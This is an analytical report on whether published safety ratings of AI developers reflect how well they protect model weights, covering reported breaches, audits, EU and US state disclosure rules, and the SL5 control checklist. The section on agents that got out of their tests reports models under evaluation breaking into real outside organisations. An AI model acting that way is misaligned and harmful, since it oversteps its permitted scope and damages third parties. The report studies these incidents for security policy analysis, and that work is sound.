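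In DeepSeek's case, the company had left a database open to the internet without a password. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security firm, found it in January 2025 "within minutes" of starting to look. Wiz says the database held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chat histories and secret keys, and that anyone who found it had full control over its operations. DeepSeek promptly secured it after Wiz got in touch.

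In April 2026 a small group in a private online forum reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies because of its hacking abilities. The group had access from the day Anthropic announced the limited release, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration, and Bloomberg's source said the group wasn't using the model for cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic told Bloomberg only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. The reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights.

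Anthropic was also the target of the break-in reported in October 2026. Cathedral, a security start-up, reached some of its sales, human resources and IT systems, along with meeting transcripts, salary information and staff messages. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's researchers failed for a few days before their AI agents got in through an outside supplier's business software in under 12 hours. Anthropic says Cathedral did not reach its source code or model weights. UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* describes the work as authorised testing under a programme for independent researchers, but Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

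The table sets these cases beside FLI's overall grades. Each grade is from the edition closest in time that included the company.

| Developer | What outsiders reached | Who brought it to light | FLI's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | A staff forum with details of its technology | Anonymous sources, more than a year later | D+ (December 2024) |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | A database with chat histories and secret keys | An outside security firm | F (July 2025) |
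| Anthropic, April 2026 | Use of a restricted model, reportedly | A person familiar with the group, through the press | C+ (July 2026) |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Some sales, staff and IT systems | The testers; Anthropic says it noticed some of the activity first | C+ (July 2026) |

The developer with the best grades had two of the four cases, more than any other developer. But the difficulty of the break-ins fits FLI's ranking. Anyone could have opened DeepSeek's database, while Cathedral's specialists failed for days before they succeeded. The grades, however, cover much besides security.

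None of the four cases is a confirmed theft of weights. The two weight leaks that RAND counted, at Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024, are closer to what a security score should predict, and both companies scored poorly in the ratings of late 2024. This is only modest support for the ratings, because the raters marked both companies down mostly for other things. Both companies also give many people access to their models as part of their business, which makes a leak more likely however well they guard their servers.

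Both of Anthropic's cases reportedly involved outside suppliers. The version of Anthropic's framework that SaferAI scored included security measures for its supply chain, so a company can still have trouble in an area its written policy covers. The policy may also have worked as intended, since its main purpose was to protect the weights and Cathedral didn't get to them. An outsider can't tell from the framework or the news whether it did.

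### Why a count of incidents misleads

The number of break-ins that the public hears about depends on more than the quality of a company's defences:

reported break-ins = attempts × share that succeed × share the company or others detect × share that become public

A developer with better security can have more publicly reported break-ins than its rival. Suppose a famous developer faces 100 serious attempts in a year and 2% succeed. If people notice 80% of the successful attempts and 75% of those become public, the public hears of 1.2 break-ins on average. A less prominent rival faces 20 attempts, of which 10% succeed. If people notice 30% of the successful attempts and half of those become public, the public hears of 0.3 on average. Both companies suffered two break-ins, but the famous one has four times as many reported cases, even though it stopped 98% of attempts and its rival stopped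 90%. These figures are invented, but large developers with valuable models probably do attract more attempts than small ones.

Detection varies even within one company. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company shut off the access the same day. DeepSeek apparently needed an outside firm to tell it about its database. A company with no monitoring could have a clean public record because nobody has noticed anything.

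Developers differ just as much in how many of their security problems become public. OpenAI's forum break-in became public because people talked to a newspaper, and if they had stayed silent, OpenAI's record would look better today. Anthropic pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems, which makes embarrassing discoveries more likely but should also make the company safer. If raters counted those discoveries against Anthropic, they would penalise a practice they want to encourage.

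The cases also involve different kinds of security. In the same week as the news about the break-in at OpenAI's forum, Fortune (2024) reported that ChatGPT's Mac app had been storing users' conversations without encryption. Only the forum break-in exposed OpenAI's research. With so few cases of each kind, adding or removing one can change how two companies compare. Without the report about Mythos, Anthropic and DeepSeek would have had one case each.

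### Agents that got out of their tests

In several other cases in 2026, a developer's own AI systems broke into other organisations. OpenAI said in July that models it was evaluating had entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and called this a "significant security incident" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that some of its models had gained access to real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had entered three outside companies earlier in the year, and nobody had noticed at the time (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed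 a fourth case in September.

These incidents provide little evidence about whether a thief could steal a developer's weights, because the developers weren't the ones broken into. SaferAI's containment criteria also don't cover a model's attacks on other companies. But the incidents are still relevant to information security, because a company that wrongly believes a test system is cut off from the internet could make the same mistake about a server that holds its weights.

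It would also be unfair to count these cases against Anthropic and OpenAI when comparing ranks, because both companies test their models' hacking abilities extensively, and a developer that never runs such tests can't have an accident during one. FLI gave each company a C+ for risk assessment in July 2026, while DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed these cases, so its July grades don't reflect them.

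Anthropic noticed part of Cathedral's intrusion before anyone reported it, but it missed its own models' intrusions for months and found them only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search its records. Other developers may have similar records that they haven't searched.

### Whether ratings change what companies do

Even a rating that measures protection poorly could push companies to improve it. TIME reported that SaferAI and FLI hoped their ratings would have this effect. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, wanted people to see which companies are "walking the walk".

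Stelling and colleagues give several reasons to expect ratings to have an effect. When one company commits to a measure, others can no longer easily claim that it is impractical. A detailed rating also shows each company what it is missing, and investors, regulators and campaigners can use the results to apply pressure. They cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. They also warn that ratings may encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for reputation. Such promises could raise a company's security score without any change in its security.

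There appears to be no documented case of a company changing a security commitment because of a rating. Companies have written more since the ratings began. Siméon Campos told Semafor that at first they "weren't even writing down their plans", and that doing so was a big step for many of them. But five months before SaferAI released its first ratings, sixteen companies had already promised in Seoul to publish frameworks. FLI links the more recent updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. Either the Seoul promises or the legal deadlines could explain the change, even if the ratings had no effect.

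xAI is the nearest thing to a positive example, since its score for required security levels rose after it published a new framework in August 2025. xAI had already promised to publish one, however, and the new version was less specific than the draft about dangerous capabilities. If the July rating influenced the text at all, it didn't make xAI's commitments stronger across the board.

Other changes went against what the raters wanted. Anthropic removed its commitment on insider threats in May 2025, seven months after SaferAI ranked the company first, and its score fell only afterwards. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Each had been publicly rated several times by then. The ratings may have prevented larger retreats, but nobody can observe what the companies would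 have done without them.

SaferAI directly influenced one security commitment by helping G42 write its framework, which later earned the highest mark for required security levels. This influence came from advice during drafting, not from a published score.

SaferAI publishes suggestions for improvement with each of its 780 scores, which makes a better test possible. Researchers could count how many of its security suggestions each company adopts in its next framework, and compare that number with the changes it makes on subjects no rater has criticised. To learn whether the model weights had become safer, they would also need to know what had changed inside the company.

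## Evidence from audits, standards and legal disclosures

Somebody has to inspect a company to learn what has changed inside it, or the company has to report to an authority that can punish it for lying. Auditors, testers and regulators already do some of this checking, and a rating of actual protection could use their findings. But few of the findings are public, and many concern protection against attackers much weaker than a state.

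### Certificates and outside scans

Business customers often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. For SOC 2, an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. For ISO 27001, an outside body checks that a company has a system for identifying its security risks, choosing controls to deal with them and reviewing the results.

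Audit reports and ISO 27001 certificates are better evidence than a company's own claims about its security. They can show, for example, that a developer promptly closes the accounts of people who leave. But the company decides which systems the examination covers. It could get a clean report on its chatbot for businesses while its researchers kept model weights on servers the auditor never examined. Under ISO 27001 the company also decides how much risk to accept, so it can earn a certificate without planning for attacks by a foreign intelligence service.

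Even a certificate that covered the weights would be weak evidence of protection against such an attacker. An auditor might check a sample of access requests to confirm that a manager approved each one. Even if every control the auditor checked worked, a state could recruit an employee whose access had been properly approved, or get in through a software flaw that nobody else knows about.

Trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that hide data from the rest of the machine, have the same problem. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial versions for AI chips are not designed to stop physical attacks, and *AI Security Priorities* treats this level of protection as insufficient for highly sensitive national security settings. Even if an auditor confirmed that a developer uses them, a state with an agent in the data centre might still be able to steal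 the weights.

An outside scan uses software to check a company's internet-facing systems for open databases, outdated programs and similar mistakes. It needs no cooperation from the company, so a rater could scan every developer in the same way each month. A scan might well have found the database that DeepSeek left open. But a clean scan means only that some of the easiest ways in are closed. It can't show who has permission to copy the weights, or whether an employee could carry them out of the building. If a company kept its weights on a network with no outside connection, the scan wouldn't detect that network, so the company's strongest protection wouldn't improve its result.

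The current ratings make almost no use of security certificates or scans. SaferAI would notice a certificate only if the company's framework mentioned it. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for good general security, which is most of what these certificates cover. None of FLI's 37 indicators concerns certificates or scans.

### Penetration tests and independent audits

In a penetration test, specialists attack a company's systems with its permission. They can combine several small weaknesses to get in, each of which an auditor might have accepted. A successful attack proves that a gap exists, but a failed one is harder to interpret, partly because the company usually sets the time limit and the rules. The result also goes out of date as the company changes its software.

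An independent auditor can examine more by reading internal records and interviewing staff, but the result depends on the standard the auditor applies. If the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own framework, a company that promised very little can pass easily.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of enforcing security standards on AI developers. It outlines four options, based on interviews with experts and a study of seven American schemes from industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care.

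| Option | How somebody would check the companies | Security that the researchers expect |
|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by the government | Audits, inspections, government penetration tests, incident and risk reports, whistleblowers | High |
| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | Vulnerability scans, periodic outside audits, incident reports | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Vulnerability scans, periodic outside audits, incident reports | Medium-low |
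| Voluntary cooperation with the government | No compulsory checks | Low |

The researchers expect only government-enforced standards to defend against states. This fits the view that scans and periodic audits aren't enough, but doesn't prove it, because none of these schemes exists yet and the ratings are the researchers' judgement. Federal authorisation and industry certification get different ratings although they rely on the same checks. According to Mitch and colleagues, an industry scheme would probably set weaker requirements to avoid discouraging companies from joining. Raters therefore need to know what an audit required as well as whether a company passed it.

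SaferAI gives developers credit for promising to have outsiders verify their containment measures, regardless of what the verifiers later find. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counts outside tests of a company's models, which are different from tests of its network. In its 2026 survey, FLI also asked companies about their financial and governance ties to each outside evaluator. The same question would be useful for security auditors, because developers normally pay them. FLI admits it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful, so even a short public statement from an auditor would improve its evidence.

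### What Europe's Code of Practice requires

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies can meet them by following a voluntary code or, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), by demonstrating compliance another way. The European Commission's powers to enforce these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026.

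Commitment 6 in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers the theft of models. A company that signs the code must set a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it means to stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing, and put measures in place to meet that goal. The code doesn't explicitly require the goal to include states, though a company setting it has to consider how capable its models are and will become. Models less capable than at least one openly downloadable model are exempt, and the duty ends once the company publishes or securely deletes a model's weights.

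Appendix 4 lists the measures, and many are specific enough to check. A company should keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights, and set up alerts for copying to devices it doesn't manage. It should encrypt stored weights to at least 256-bit security and review at least every six months who and what can access them. It should also run background checks on people who could get access, and limit how many can use the weights without extra safeguards, though the code sets no maximum. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim if it justifies the change.

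The appendix also lists ways to check that security works, including frequent attempts to break in, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and tests of employees' integrity. It calls for regular outside security reviews only at companies whose internal expertise is inadequate, so a company that considers its own experts good enough could argue that it needs no outside review.

The European AI Office receives much more information about developers' security than the public does. By the time a company puts a model on the market, it must give the office a report with its Security Goal, all its security measures and an explanation of how they meet the goal. The report must include any available outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and the company may not redact it unless national security law requires that. If weights are stolen, the company must tell the office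 within five days of learning that its model was involved. The public gets a high-level summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Companies can remove anything from the summary that would weaken their security or reveal sensitive commercial information.

A rater at the AI Office could therefore score Commitment 6 far better than SaferAI or FLI can, but the office may not have enough people to read the reports closely. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and worried that it lacked the capacity to follow frontier developments.

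### What American states require

California's SB 53 applies most fully to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires them to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law sets no minimum level of protection and requires no security audit. Developers may redact details to protect their security or trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

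SB 53 also makes published security claims somewhat more credible. A large developer must follow its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A rater could reasonably trust a precise sentence in a framework more than the same sentence in a blog post. But the deterrent is modest. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, while training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions.

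Other information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days. But *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's copy of the law, counts the theft of weights as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A spy who copied a model just to study it would probably not trigger a report. Legislators had narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and from 2027 the public will see only anonymised totals, so raters can't tell which company had an incident.

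New York's RAISE Act changed substantially after the legislature passed it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised the original bill for requiring reasonable cybersecurity protections and barring the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 mostly requires companies to describe and follow their own approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Her office said that large developers would have to publish information about their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. The final act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so raters can't yet judge how much the published information will reveal about security.

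Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits under SB 315, but these start in 2028, so there are no findings yet. How useful the audits are for scoring security will depend on whether auditors test how well a company protects its model weights or only whether it followed its framework. If only the authorities receive the detailed findings, raters will be able to record that an audit took place but not how well the company did.

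FLI showed its 2026 reviewers the relevant parts of the European code and the three state laws as background, but did not ask them to grade companies on compliance.

### The SL5 standard as a checklist

Since March 2026, assessors have had a draft list of controls for checking a company's security against the strongest attackers. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, whose technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from leading AI developers. They thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, though this doesn't imply endorsement. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Stein-Perlman had asked for much the same option.

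The draft builds on a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It takes controls from ten of the catalogue's families, such as access control and personnel security, and adds what each control should mean at SL5. It places the most sensitive systems in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas inside a network with no outside connection. The right-hand column below gives examples of how an assessor could test four of the controls.

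| Control in the draft | A possible check |
|---|---|
| Two people must approve critical operations on protected models | Try to copy the weights with one person's approval |
| Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in a Weight Enclave | Try to run an unsigned program there |
| A physical limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave | Measure the fastest possible transfer |
| At least two cleared people must be present in secure areas | Compare door records with staff rotas |

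The physical limit could slow a thief down even if every other defence failed. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the connection carries at most 1 million bits per second. Copying everything would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days, which gives the company a long time to notice. (These figures are only an illustration.)

Checks like these would produce much firmer evidence than a framework does, but the draft isn't yet a complete test. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as building secure facilities and getting new features into chips, and leaves most ordinary controls for later versions. Where it gives no value, each company chooses its own, so two companies could pass with protections of different strength. The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help, so an assessor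 could confirm that a company had followed the vetting rules without knowing whether they would stop a foreign agent.

No developer is likely to reach SL5 soon. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice falls short of SL5 and that, on the present path, AI systems will probably automate AI research before any developer reaches it. A pass-or-fail score would therefore have the same problem as AI Lab Watch's scores, which were close to zero for nearly every developer. Publishing the result for each control would show progress much earlier. Of the ratings, AI Lab Watch had the most obvious use for a list of controls, but it stopped updating six months before the draft came out.

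Raters should also check which standard a company has met. NIST is developing versions of the catalogue for AI, in a project it now calls Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. Its January 2026 outline for predictive AI (NIST, 2026) starts from the agency's "moderate" set of controls, the middle one of three, so a company could truthfully claim to follow NIST's controls for AI and still be far below SL5.

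### One control under two scoring rules

Suppose a developer keeps 40 copies of its best model's weights and promises in its framework to encrypt them all to 256-bit security and keep the keys in dedicated security chips. Such promises are easy to find. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a template for companies based mainly on the European code, and an earlier version from METR (2025) already lists encryption of model weights.

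A rule based on developers' promises might work like SaferAI's scale. A developer that describes in substantial detail how it encrypts files, but doesn't explain who can decrypt them, would get 75%.

An evidence-based rule could leave the score blank until an independent assessor has looked for copies, including any missing from the developer's own register. The developer would then get 0% if any copy is unencrypted, 50% if all are encrypted, and 100% if all are encrypted and testers using an ordinary employee's account fail to obtain a readable copy.

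| What happens | Promise-based score | Evidence-based score |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes its framework | 75% | Not verified |
| An assessor finds that 37 of the 40 copies are encrypted | 75% | 0% |
| The developer encrypts the other three, and the assessor confirms it | 75% | 50% |
| Testers try to get a readable copy and fail | 75% | 100% |

The promise-based score stays the same throughout because the framework's text doesn't change. The score after the first inspection is zero, even though the developer had encrypted 92.5% of its copies, because a thief needs only one unencrypted copy.

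A rival that had encrypted all its copies but hadn't said so in its framework would get 0% under the promise-based rule. Under the evidence-based rule, it could get at least 50% if it gave an assessor access and allowed the result to be published. That result could be a single dated sentence confirming that every copy the assessor found was encrypted.

The 100% figure would still need a label giving the kind of attacker and the date, because the testers had only an ordinary employee's access, and a researcher could make a new copy the next day and forget to encrypt it.
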